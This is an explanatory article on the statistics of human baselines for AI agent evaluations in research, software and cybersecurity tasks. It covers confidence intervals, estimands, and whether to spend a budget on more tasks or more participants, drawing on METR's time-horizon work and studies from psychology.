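# Designing human baselines for AI research, software and cybersecurity tasks: how many tasks and subjects give usable confidence intervals

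## What a human baseline measures

A human baseline measures how people perform on the same tasks as an AI system. Evaluators collect baselines because an AI system's score is hard to interpret alone. A 40% pass rate could be weak or strong, depending on how well skilled people would do. In AI research, software and cybersecurity, the tasks are usually small projects, such as fixing a bug in a library or making a program run faster. The AI system is an agent, meaning a language model plus software that lets it run commands, see the results and continue without help.

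*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes a task to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another. The instructions leave out the conversion rules, so the person or agent has to infer them from example files. People take about 56 minutes to complete it. For a task like this, METR, the research non-profit that ran the study, normally has several engineers make one attempt each as baseliners (people recruited to attempt tasks for a baseline). The agent makes several runs. The baseliners and the agent get the same written instructions and computer environment, and the same automatic scorer checks their submissions.

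Developers and evaluators use such comparisons to judge whether AI can do AI research or serious cyber work. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to using capability measurements to determine which safeguards they need, and METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* lists automated AI research among the capabilities that developers watch. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and plans stronger security and monitoring before it gets there. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. That measurement depends on someone's judgment of how long the tasks take a person.

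### Four comparisons

**Success rate within a time limit** measures how often a person or agent finishes a task before time runs out. If four of five engineers and six of eight agent runs pass a task within two hours, the comparison is 80% against 75%. The result depends heavily on the limit. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 large software projects, allows agents 2 to 10 hours per task but estimates that a human expert would need 40 to 400 hours. Engineers held to the agents' limits would presumably finish almost nothing, so their success rate would be a poor guide to their ability.

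**Score after a fixed time.** Some tasks have no finish line. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks, includes one where the aim is to make a small GPU program run as fast as possible. Baseliners had eight hours and instructions to get the best score they could. Here the question is who has got further when the budget is spent, and a different budget can change the answer. In METR's earlier tests agents often beat people on small, cheap problems and fell behind as budgets grew, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* recounts. (The metric of the title replaces hours with dollars: it is the spending level at which an agent and a person buy the same improvement.)

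A human baseline can measure how long a task takes a competent person, which doesn't require running an AI. For HCAST, a suite of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, METR set a target score and paid bonuses for reaching it and for being faster than other baseliners. METR seldom compares these times with the agent's own running time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but the exact figure varies too much with the provider and set-up to be worth reporting.

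An agent's **time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long people take to complete it, at which the agent is likely to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR reads it off a curve fitted to the agent's success rates across tasks with different human completion times. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. This does not mean that o3 can work alone for 110 minutes, or that it has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

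### Samples, errors and intervals

Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks, once each, and passes 12. Those 20 tasks are a *sample* that stands for a larger *population* of tasks, perhaps every software job of similar size that a company might give the agent. The agent passed 60% of the sample, but its pass rate across the population could easily be 50% or 70%, since another 20 tasks could have given a different rate.

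The *standard error* is the typical size of that chance discrepancy. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or about 11 percentage points. With 80 tasks it would be 5.5 points. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, which is a large part of why precise studies cost so much.

A *95% confidence interval* extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, in this case from 39% to 81%. This formula is an approximation, and a rougher one when n is small. If researchers repeated the whole study many times with fresh tasks, roughly 95 in every 100 intervals built this way would contain the population's true rate, though nobody can tell whether a particular interval is one of them. The interval reflects only the sources of chance included in the calculation. A faulty scorer or a habit of choosing tasks that are easy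 to score can shift the whole interval without widening it. The interval also leaves out uncertainty in anything that analysts treat as exactly known. For example, METR's intervals for time horizons treat the human times as known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) let those times vary, and the intervals widened by 14%.

The *bootstrap* produces an interval by resampling the data. Each round draws 20 results at random from the agent's 12 passes and 8 failures, putting each result back before the next draw, and calculates the pass rate. After 10,000 rounds, discarding the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the rates leaves a range of 40% to 80%, close to the formula's answer. The method is most useful for quantities that have no simple formula, such as the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues resample at three levels: task families (groups of similar tasks), then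 tasks within them, then runs. Resampling cannot add variety that the sample lacks. If the agent had passed all 20 tasks, every round would give 100%, so the interval would have no width and would understate the uncertainty.

Completion times need a different kind of average, the *geometric mean*, which multiplies the times together and takes the cube root for three times, the fourth root for four, and so on. If three engineers take 30, 40 and 180 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes. The ordinary mean is 83 minutes, longer than two of the three needed, because the one slow attempt affects it much more.

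The geometric mean suits times that follow a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Taking twice the typical time is then about as common as taking half of it. If the typical time is 60 minutes and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of two, about two thirds of people will finish in between 30 minutes and 2 hours, and about 95% in between 15 minutes and 4 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that their baseliners' times were roughly lognormal and that the geometric mean predicted agents' success better than the ordinary mean did.

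### The estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity a study is designed to estimate, including the tasks and people it is meant to cover. Two researchers who choose different estimands can correctly report very different confidence intervals from the same data.

Suppose a baseline has seven tasks, each with a fixed time budget, as in RE-Bench. The gap on each task is the agent's average score minus the people's average score. In this invented example, the gaps are +40, +30, +20, +10, 0, −10 and −20 points, with a mean of +10, and there are enough attempts and runs to estimate each gap with a standard error of 5 points.

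If the estimand is the average gap on *these seven tasks*, the only uncertainty comes from the attempts and runs. The standard error of the mean is 5/√7, or 1.9 points, and the 95% interval is about +6 to +14, so the agent is ahead.

If the estimand is the average gap on *tasks of this kind*, the seven tasks are a sample, and the standard error depends on how much their gaps differ. The standard deviation of the gaps is 21.6 points, so the standard error is 21.6/√7, or 8.2. With only seven tasks, the multiplier also rises from 1.96 to about 2.45. The interval now runs from −10 to +30 points, so the agent could be ahead or behind. Even this wider interval assumes that the seven tasks resemble a random draw from tasks of this kind, and tasks are rarely chosen that way.

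Published error bars differ in the same way. *SWE-Marathon* gives each agent five trials on each of 20 tasks and computes the standard error from the number of trials. At a success rate of 30%, 100 trials give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. That is reasonable for those 20 tasks, if anything a little cautious, but too small for a claim about new tasks. If all five trials on a task always had the same outcome, the 100 trials would be no more informative than 20, and the standard error would be about 10 points.

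In the release note for version 1.1 of its task suite, METR (2026) says its intervals refer to an entirely new set of tasks. This makes them wide, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320. Such intervals are poorly suited to narrower questions, such as whether a model's performance on the same tasks has changed. When METR moved its evaluations from one software platform to another, o3's horizon on the original tasks went from 94 minutes (interval 49 to 171) to 78 (39 to 150). A task-by-task comparison showed that o3 scored significantly higher on the old platform, a difference that the overlapping intervals don't reveal.

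A time horizon is defined relative to a distribution of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives this definition. Let D be a distribution of tasks, and let p(t) be an agent's average probability of success on tasks from D whose human completion time is t. If p(t) falls steadily as t grows, the agent's 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) = 0.5. Replacing D with another distribution can change the horizon even if the agent stays the same.

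In version 1.1, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones. Its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Noise and the move to a new platform account for some of this, but METR thinks it likely that the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts that the quantity it estimates has changed slightly.

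A larger change in the task population can matter more. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead Epoch's capabilities index. The estimand should also specify the people, because Kwa and colleagues caution that a horizon is always relative to the baseliners' skill and prior knowledge of the work.

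### What baselines cost

Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Tasks that take seconds accounted for 249 of the attempts, so nearly all the hours went into the other 558, which averaged about four and a half hours each. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for skilled labour in a cost comparison described by The Decoder, that time would cost roughly $380,000. This figure only illustrates the scale, since METR paid its baseliners under a separate scheme that included bonuses. Staff also had to review screen and audio recordings to catch cheating.

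Much of this effort yields no completion time. From about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, METR kept 286 successful ones. The rest included failures, attempts at tasks outside the study's selection and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. The 286 successes average fewer than four for each of the 76 HCAST tasks that had human baselines. METR had to estimate the time for another 21 tasks.

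Long tasks are harder to baseline because a single attempt can take a working day or more and may still fail. Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Agents are far easier to schedule. A full evaluation involves around 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day, although repairs and checking extend this to a week or two.

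Good tasks are also expensive to write from scratch, Kwa explained in a comment on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), so the METR team made roughly the smallest number that would give acceptable error bars. Kwa also described the time horizon as an interpretable measure that uses data inefficiently.

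## Why adding tasks usually narrows the interval more than adding subjects

An evaluator with money left over can hire more people for the existing tasks or build new tasks. If the aim is to compare an agent with people on a general kind of work, new tasks usually narrow the interval more, because the people and the tasks are separate samples. Hiring more people reduces the chance error from who took part, but the result still depends on the same few tasks and their peculiarities.

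### Fixed and random factors

Psychologists met this problem in studies of language. Suppose a researcher times 50 people as they recognise 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and finds that they are faster on the nouns. The standard analysis once averaged over the words and checked only whether the difference was consistent across people. It treated people as a *random factor*, a sample from a larger population, and words as a *fixed factor*, the only words of interest. But if these 20 nouns happen to be unusually easy, another 50 people will also recognise them faster, even though the difference may disappear with new words.

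The psychologist Herbert Clark argued in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) that researchers who want to draw conclusions about language in general have to treat the words, as well as the people, as a sample. He recommended a test that combines F₁, which compares the squared effect with its variation across people, and F₂, which compares it with its variation across words. The combined statistic, min F′, satisfies 1/min F′ = 1/F₁ + 1/F₂, so the errors from the two samples add up. An effect with F₁ = 12 and F₂ = 3 has a min F′ of only 2.4.

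Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to measure how often such tests give false positives. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Min F′ avoided this, but was very conservative when the words differed little or when the effect was much the same for everyone.

Jeroen Raaijmakers, another psychologist, later objected that carefully matching the words in the two conditions removes much of the problem, so an analysis across people can be enough. In a human baseline the matching is as close as possible, because the agent and the people attempt the same tasks. This cancels out differences in overall difficulty, but it doesn't remove the variation that arises because an agent can be far ahead of people on one task and far behind on the next.

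In 2014, Jacob Westfall, David Kenny and Charles Judd worked out how a study's *power*, its probability of detecting an effect that exists, depends on its samples of participants and stimuli. When all participants respond to the same stimuli, adding participants typically raises power only up to a ceiling below 100%, which can be low if there are few stimuli. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) extends the method to more designs. In one example, the effect is medium-sized and differences between stimuli make up 30% of the total variance. With unlimited participants, the calculated power is only about 20% for eight stimuli and about 70% for 32. The paper also cites a review of one research field in which the average study had 80 participants and 12 stimuli.

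Judd and colleagues recommend enlarging whichever sample contributes more variance, or the smaller sample if the two contribute about equally, because adding ten stimuli to a study that has ten helps far more than adding ten participants to a study that has 300. For the same reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a replication use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original.

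*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational testing in 1972, handles any number of samples at once. A *G study* estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from tasks, from raters, and from particular combinations of them. A *D study* uses those estimates to predict the precision of other designs, such as ones with more tasks or fewer raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) is a small example. Its G study had 30 writers, two tasks of each type, two human raters and seven AI raters, and its D studies examined other designs. An evaluator planning a human baseline can do the same with a pilot.

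AI evaluators have started to adopt this distinction under other names. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, separates *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider set of similar questions. In results published with *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

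### The variance of the average gap

A task's gap is the agent's true success rate on it minus the true success rate of skilled people. The variance of this gap across tasks is τ², the between-task variance. The study can only estimate each gap. If n people attempt the task once each, their average has an error variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the within-task variance for people. If the agent makes r runs, its average has an error variance of a²/r, where a² is the within-task variance for the agent.

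These three sources of variation are independent, so the observed gap on a randomly chosen task has variance τ² + σ²/n + a²/r. Averaging over T independent tasks divides this by T:

**Var(average gap) = (τ² + σ²/n + a²/r) / T**

Multiplied out, the expression becomes τ²/T + σ²/(nT) + a²/(rT). The product nT is the total number of human attempts, so spreading the same attempts over more tasks leaves the error from people, σ²/(nT), unchanged and reduces the error from the choice of tasks, τ²/T. Adding people to the existing tasks reduces only the error from people.

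An analyst can calculate the interval from the spread of the observed gaps across tasks, without estimating the three variances separately, because that spread reflects all of them. More tasks also give a better estimate of the spread, which lowers the multiplier for a 95% interval. The multiplier comes from the t-distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom and falls from 2.45 with seven tasks to 2.00 with 70.

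The advantage of more tasks depends on τ², and the available evidence suggests that gaps vary a good deal. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with people recruited online on questions from nine existing test sets. The model was 32 percentage points more accurate than the people's majority answer on BIG-Bench, a mixed collection of reasoning problems, but 2 points less accurate on Hidden Agenda, which tests whether people can spot deception. The average gap over the nine sets is 15 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Treating the sets as a sample of possible question sets gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 23 points. Some of the spread is chance, since the smallest sets had only 60 test questions, but most of it would remain if more people answered the same questions. The participants were not experts and the questions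 were not long projects, so the figures are only a rough guide to agent tasks.

Agents' results may vary even more on longer tasks. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If people had the same success rate on all those tasks, and GPT-5 passed half its runs on each mixed task, τ would be about 0.41, or 41 percentage points.

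Analysts can easily leave τ² out by accident. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI models with expert reviewers of scientific papers. On factual correctness, a paper-by-paper comparison gave a p-value of 0.046 for the difference between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2. A statistical model fitted to the individual points in the reviews gave a p-value below 0.001, which the study attributes to greater statistical power. That model allows some papers to be harder than others for every reviewer, but it has no term that allows the human–AI gap to differ between papers. This omission could also partly explain the smaller p-value.

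### Seventy attempts

Suppose an evaluator has the budget for 70 attempts and must decide how many tasks to spread them over. Suppose also that τ is 0.35 and σ² is 0.20, that a different person makes each attempt, and that the agent makes enough runs for its own noise to be negligible. For pass-or-fail results, σ² can't exceed 0.25, and it is 0.20 when about 72% of people pass.

| Tasks | People per task | Standard error | 95% interval for new tasks |
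|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 0.143 | ±0.35 |
| 14 | 5 | 0.108 | ±0.23 |
| 35 | 2 | 0.080 | ±0.16 |
| 70 | 1 | 0.068 | ±0.135 |
| 7 | unlimited | 0.132 | ±0.32 |

RE-Bench has seven tasks, and with that many, an observed lead of 30 points would be compatible with no lead. Even an unlimited number of people on each task would only narrow the interval from ±35 points to ±32, because 86% of the variance came from the choice of tasks. With 35 tasks and two people on each, a lead of 20 points would be clear.

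Suppose the evaluator has run the study with seven tasks and ten people on each, and can fund another 70 attempts. Adding ten more people to each task narrows the interval from ±0.35 to ±0.34. Building seven new tasks with ten people on each narrows it to ±0.22.

For a claim about only the seven tasks in the study, the variance is σ²/70, which gives an interval of about ±0.10. How the attempts are spread across tasks no longer affects the width. A study with 70 tasks and one person on each would have the same interval for a claim about its own 70 tasks.

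Ignoring the agent's noise is usually harmless, because it costs little to run the agent several times on each task and average the results. If a² were 0.10 and the agent made five runs per task, the standard error would rise by 3% in the design with 70 tasks and by 7% in the design with seven.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same trade-off for repeated runs by AI models. Each of 16 models tried each of 99 LeetCode programming problems five times under each of two prompts. Treating one model's 495 runs under a prompt as independent produced an interval about half the correct width for a claim about new problems, and about twice the correct width for a claim about those 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking could not be told apart.

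Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, because the models on average got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. These were short, single-response problems with the models set to fairly low randomness, and repetition could help more on long agent tasks. People also differ from one another more than a model's runs do. Under the assumptions of the 70-attempt example, going from one person per task to unlimited people would narrow the interval by 38% if the number of tasks stayed the same.

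### When the same people attempt several tasks

So far we have assumed that each attempt comes from a different person, but few evaluators can arrange this. An evaluator who has found a good engineer will naturally want them to attempt several tasks. If that engineer is unusually strong, they raise the human score on every task they attempt, so the errors don't cancel out as they would across different people.

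Let s² be the part of σ² that comes from stable differences in skill, and suppose each person attempts k tasks. The nT attempts then come from only nT/k people, so skill contributes ks²/(nT) to the variance. The original formula already includes s²/(nT) of this. The rest is an extra term:

**Var(average gap) = (τ² + σ²/n + a²/r) / T + (k − 1)s² / (nT)**

When the same P people attempt every task, the total contribution from skill is s²/P. This doesn't depend on T, so adding tasks can't reduce it.

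Suppose s² is 0.05, a quarter of σ², and ten people make seven attempts each. If they all attempt the same seven tasks, the standard error of the average gap is 0.157. If each person gets seven different tasks, 70 in all, it falls to 0.094 for the same number of hours. Using 70 separate people would lower it further, to 0.068. With only ten people, the standard error can't fall below about 0.07 however many tasks they attempt, so an evaluator who gets close to that limit should hire more people.

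Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found a limit of this kind in benchmarks where an AI model judges other models' answers. A judge that favours one system tends to do so on question after question, so adding questions doesn't average the bias away. Anand measured reliability as the share of variation in average scores that reflects real differences between systems, with 0.8 as the usual standard. On MT-Bench, a well-known benchmark, a single judge could not quite reach 0.8 with any number of questions, and reaching it took five judges. This held even when the possible judges were six current models. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, with a broader panel that included a deliberately weak judge, a single judge needed 153 questions to match two judges with 30.

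When judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the limit rose substantially, to 0.986, and one judge was enough. The equivalent term for human baseliners could also be large or small depending on the tasks and scoring, so an evaluator should estimate it from people who attempt several tasks instead of assuming a value.

Judd and colleagues show that in psychology experiments, giving each participant different stimuli always yields more power than giving everyone the same ones, if the number of responses per person is unchanged. With 30 participants and 15 responses each, this requires 450 stimuli instead of 15, which may be impossible to produce. As a compromise, they split the participants into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 stimuli, for 45 in total. An evaluator with ten engineers could split them into two groups of five and give each group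 its own tasks.

Other things that every task shares, typically the scoring method and the agent's set-up, behave like a shared group of people. Adding tasks under the same scoring method doesn't change the effect of choosing that method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends that evaluators either repeat the analysis with other choices and average the results, or report how much the result depends on the choice.

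### When tasks are expensive to build

If tasks were free to build, the best design would always be one person per task, but they cost money, particularly in this field, where someone has to write the instructions, prepare the computer environment, build a scorer and check that it works. Suppose building a task costs as much as c attempts. A task with n people then costs as much as c + n attempts, and a budget of B attempts pays for T = B/(c + n) tasks.

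Leaving out the agent's noise and the extra term for shared people, the variance is:

(τ² + σ²/n)(c + n)/B = (cτ² + σ² + nτ² + cσ²/n)/B

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on n. As n grows, nτ² rises because each task uses up more of the budget, while cσ²/n falls because each gap is better measured. Setting the derivative, τ² − cσ²/n², to zero gives the best number of people per task:

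**n = √(cσ²/τ²)**

With τ = 0.35 and σ² = 0.20, the best number of people per task is about 1 when building a task costs as much as one attempt, 3 when it costs as much as five, and 6 when it costs as much as 20. This number doesn't depend on the total budget, so an evaluator with twice the money should build twice as many tasks and keep the same number of people on each.

The next table gives the increase in the standard error, for the same budget, from choosing a different number of people per task.

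| Cost of building a task | 1 person | 3 people | 6 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | best | +8% | +30% | +56% |
| 5 attempts | +13% | best | +6% | +19% |
| 20 attempts | +29% | +4% | best | +3% |

Three people per task is at most 8% worse than the best choice here, so it is a reasonable default when the costs are uncertain. Ten people per task is a poor choice unless tasks are expensive. These percentages leave out the t-multiplier, which makes designs with very few tasks somewhat worse than they appear in the table.

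Zhou and colleagues derived the same rule for repeated runs, with the cost of a new problem in place of c. On their LeetCode problems, the best number of runs per problem was about 0.53 times the square root of that cost, where the cost is measured in runs. A second run becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs as much as about 3.5 runs, and five runs are best only when it costs as much as about 88. They also found that doing too many runs does little harm when new problems are expensive.

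Kwa and colleagues collected human attempts at 148 tasks, about five and a half per task. With the variances assumed here, that would be the best allocation if building a task cost as much as running about 18 attempts. The comparison is loose because METR also needed several successful attempts at a task to estimate its completion time, and many of the tasks took only seconds.

### When more people are the better purchase

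Some decisions depend on a single task, such as when a company wants to know whether an agent can do one particular job as well as its own engineers. There is then no between-task variance to reduce, so all the money should go on attempts and runs. With σ² still at 0.20, ten people give an interval of roughly ±0.28 and 70 people give ±0.10. The same applies when an evaluator cares only about a short list of specific tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers the related question of how much AI helps people, recommends that every study specify the people, tasks and AI set-up that its findings are meant to cover. An evaluator who does this before recruiting will know whether to include τ² in the calculation.

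People can also vary so much more than tasks do that the choice of tasks hardly affects the result. If τ were 0.05 instead of 0.35, the standard error from 70 attempts would be 0.057 with seven tasks and 0.054 with 70. If building a task costs as much as five attempts, the best number of people per task would rise from 3 to 20. Differences between people could dominate in this way if the tasks were close variants of one another, although a claim based on them would then cover only a narrow kind of work. This is more likely for outcomes such as completion time, where one competent person may take several times as long as another.

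A more common reason to put several people on each task is to find broken tasks. If a single engineer fails, the task may be hard, the engineer may be unsuited to it, or the scorer may be rejecting correct work. If 72% of people can pass a sound task, one person will fail it 28% of the time, but three people will all fail it only about 2% of the time. Three failures out of three are therefore a good reason to inspect the task, though it may just be difficult.

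Adding tasks does not remove this kind of error if the new tasks are broken as often as the old ones. Suppose the agent and people are equally good, but on 5% of tasks a faulty scorer passes everything the agent submits and fails everything people submit. The agent will appear 5 percentage points ahead, and a larger study will only narrow the interval around that wrong answer. Reviewing each task carefully may help more than adding tasks or people.

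Repeated attempts are also the only way to separate τ² from σ². With one person per task, the overall interval for new tasks is still valid, but the evaluator can't tell whether the gaps vary because the tasks differ or because the people do. The evaluator therefore can't calculate the interval for the tasks in the study or the best allocation for the next study. Only some tasks need repeats. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half their problems were enough to estimate the relative size of the two variances on the other half, with only slightly more error than five runs gave. An evaluator could similarly assign three people to each task in a random subset and one to each of the rest.

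## How wide intervals are when there are few tasks

RE-Bench has seven tasks and *SWE-Marathon* has 20. With so few tasks, chance can change a measured success rate substantially. If an agent attempts n independent tasks once each and passes about half of them, the 95% interval for its success rate on new tasks extends roughly 98/√n percentage points on either side of the estimate.

| Independent tasks | 95% half-width near a 50% success rate |
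|---|---|
| 7 | ±37 points |
| 20 | ±22 points |
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 200 | ±7 points |
| 385 | ±5 points |

Going from 7 tasks to 20 cuts the half-width by 15 percentage points, while going from 200 to 385 cuts it by only two. The table also applies to people's success rates if a different person attempts each task. The half-width for the gap between an agent's success rate and people's on the same tasks depends on how often both succeed or both fail on a task. If each passes about half the tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the gap has the same half-width as either rate alone. If their results are uncorrelated, the half-width is 1.4 times as large.

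### Small samples and the textbook formula

The formula behind the table relies on the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, however the individual results are distributed. The approximation can be poor with few tasks, especially when the success rate is near 0 or 100%.

Suppose an agent passes six of seven tasks, or 86%. The textbook interval runs from 60% to 112%, although no success rate can exceed 100%. The lower end is also misleading, because it suggests that the agent would pass well over half of all such tasks.

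The textbook method calculates the standard error as if the observed rate were the true one. The *Wilson interval* instead tries every possible true rate, calculates the standard error at that rate, and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result. For x successes in n tasks, this gives

**(x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)/(n + 3.84)**

The interval's centre is close to the success rate the agent would have had with two extra successes and two extra failures. This pulls extreme results towards 50% and keeps the interval between 0% and 100%. For an agent that succeeds on six of seven tasks, the interval runs from 49% to 97%.

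A *Bayesian interval* starts from an assumption about how plausible each true success rate is before the data are seen. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, then after x successes in n tasks the true rate has a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. For six successes in seven tasks, the interval runs from 47% to 97%. Given the starting assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of being in that range.

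| Method | 6 of 7 tasks | 20 of 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | 60% to 112% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 49% to 97% | 84% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 47% to 97% | 84% to 99.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 42% to 99.6% | 83% to 100% |

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate, which usually makes it wider than necessary. Avoiding the textbook interval in the first row matters much more than which of the other three an evaluator chooses. With six passes in seven tasks, the textbook interval would lead an evaluator to conclude that the agent passes more than half of such tasks, but the other three methods don't support that conclusion.

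### Miller's recommendations and the case against them

Much current advice on error bars for AI evaluations comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population. Miller recommends calculating standard errors with the central limit theorem, adjusting them when questions come in related groups, and comparing two models by their differences on each question. This last step, called a *paired comparison*, helps when the models tend to do badly on the same questions. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, provided the scores contain no run-to-run noise and both models' scores vary equally.

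 Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half.

In the same example, a test needs an estimated 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. With the corrected variance, it needs about 727. Under the same formula and corrected variance, the difference would have to be about 18 points for a study with 20 tasks to have the same chance of detecting it, and about 31 points for a study with seven.

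In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) agree that evaluations need error bars but argue against using the central limit theorem with fewer than a few hundred results. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100% and generating 200 datasets for each rate and test size. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, textbook 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close.

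A 2.5-percentage-point shortfall in coverage at 100 questions is fairly mild, equivalent to making the interval about 10% too narrow. The shortfall is much larger in the smallest studies. Under the same assumptions, a textbook 95% interval from seven tasks contains the true rate only about 71% of the time. A quarter of such studies end with zero or seven successes, which gives an interval of zero width.

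Bowyer and colleagues found similar failures with related questions and with paired comparisons. In small samples of related questions, Miller's adjustment for groups did not correct the coverage, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave correct coverage. These simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, which analyse the data under the same assumptions used to generate it. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the true distribution of success rates for unrelated questions, the Bayesian intervals became too wide in small samples, which is usually a safer error than being too narrow.

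The two papers agree more than the second one's title suggests. Miller's main examples have thousands of questions, enough for the central limit theorem to work well. Miller's advice to pair results and account for related questions applies at any size. For a small human baseline, a Wilson interval is an easy choice for a single pass rate, and a paired Bayesian interval suits a gap based on one pass-or-fail result per side on each task. The t-multiplier from the previous section works better when each task's gap is an average over several people and runs. On single pass-or-fail results, Bowyer and colleagues found the t-multiplier improved coverage but could produce intervals too wide to be useful.

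### Perfect scores and 99% reliability

If an agent passes 20 tasks out of 20, its true failure rate could still be about 14%. An agent with that failure rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, after n successes in n tasks, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. This limit is one-sided, so the 14% is slightly lower than the 16% or 17% implied by the two-sided intervals in the table above.

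The textbook interval is particularly unreliable at high success rates. An agent with a true success rate of 95% will pass all 20 tasks 36% of the time, and the textbook interval will then exclude the true rate. Its coverage is therefore about 64%, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more takes 299 successes in a row. METR similarly estimates, in its note on the limits of time horizons, that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 228 tasks across all lengths.

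Even 300 tasks would leave a good deal of uncertainty. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail three of them on average. The Wilson interval for 297 successes runs from 97.1% to 99.7%, so the failure rate could be as low as 0.3% or as high as 2.9%.

Label noise, meaning tasks with wrong or unfair scoring, is another obstacle to measuring a 99% horizon. METR says it would have to be far below 1%. If six of the 300 tasks are impossible to pass, a perfect agent scores 98%, and METR would estimate every agent's 99% horizon as zero. A 50% horizon is much less sensitive to a few broken tasks. The tasks would also have to be very short for current agents to reach 99%, and METR expects such short tasks to be harder to design and to baseline reliably.

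### Related tasks

METR asks for diverse tasks because 300 similar ones could miss the type of task that an agent fails in practice. Similar tasks also provide less information. An agent that can exploit one kind of security flaw will probably pass several tasks built around that flaw, so the second success is weaker evidence of its general ability than the first.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how similar results are within a task family. It is 0 if two tasks from the same family are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if all tasks in a family always have the same result. Suppose each family has m tasks and each result has variance v. The average for a family combines m variances of v and m(m − 1) covariances of ρv, all divided by m². Its variance is therefore v(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. Independent tasks would give v/m, so the correlation multiplies the variance by

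**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

The *effective number of tasks* is the number of tasks divided by the design effect. An estimate from that many independent tasks would be equally precise.

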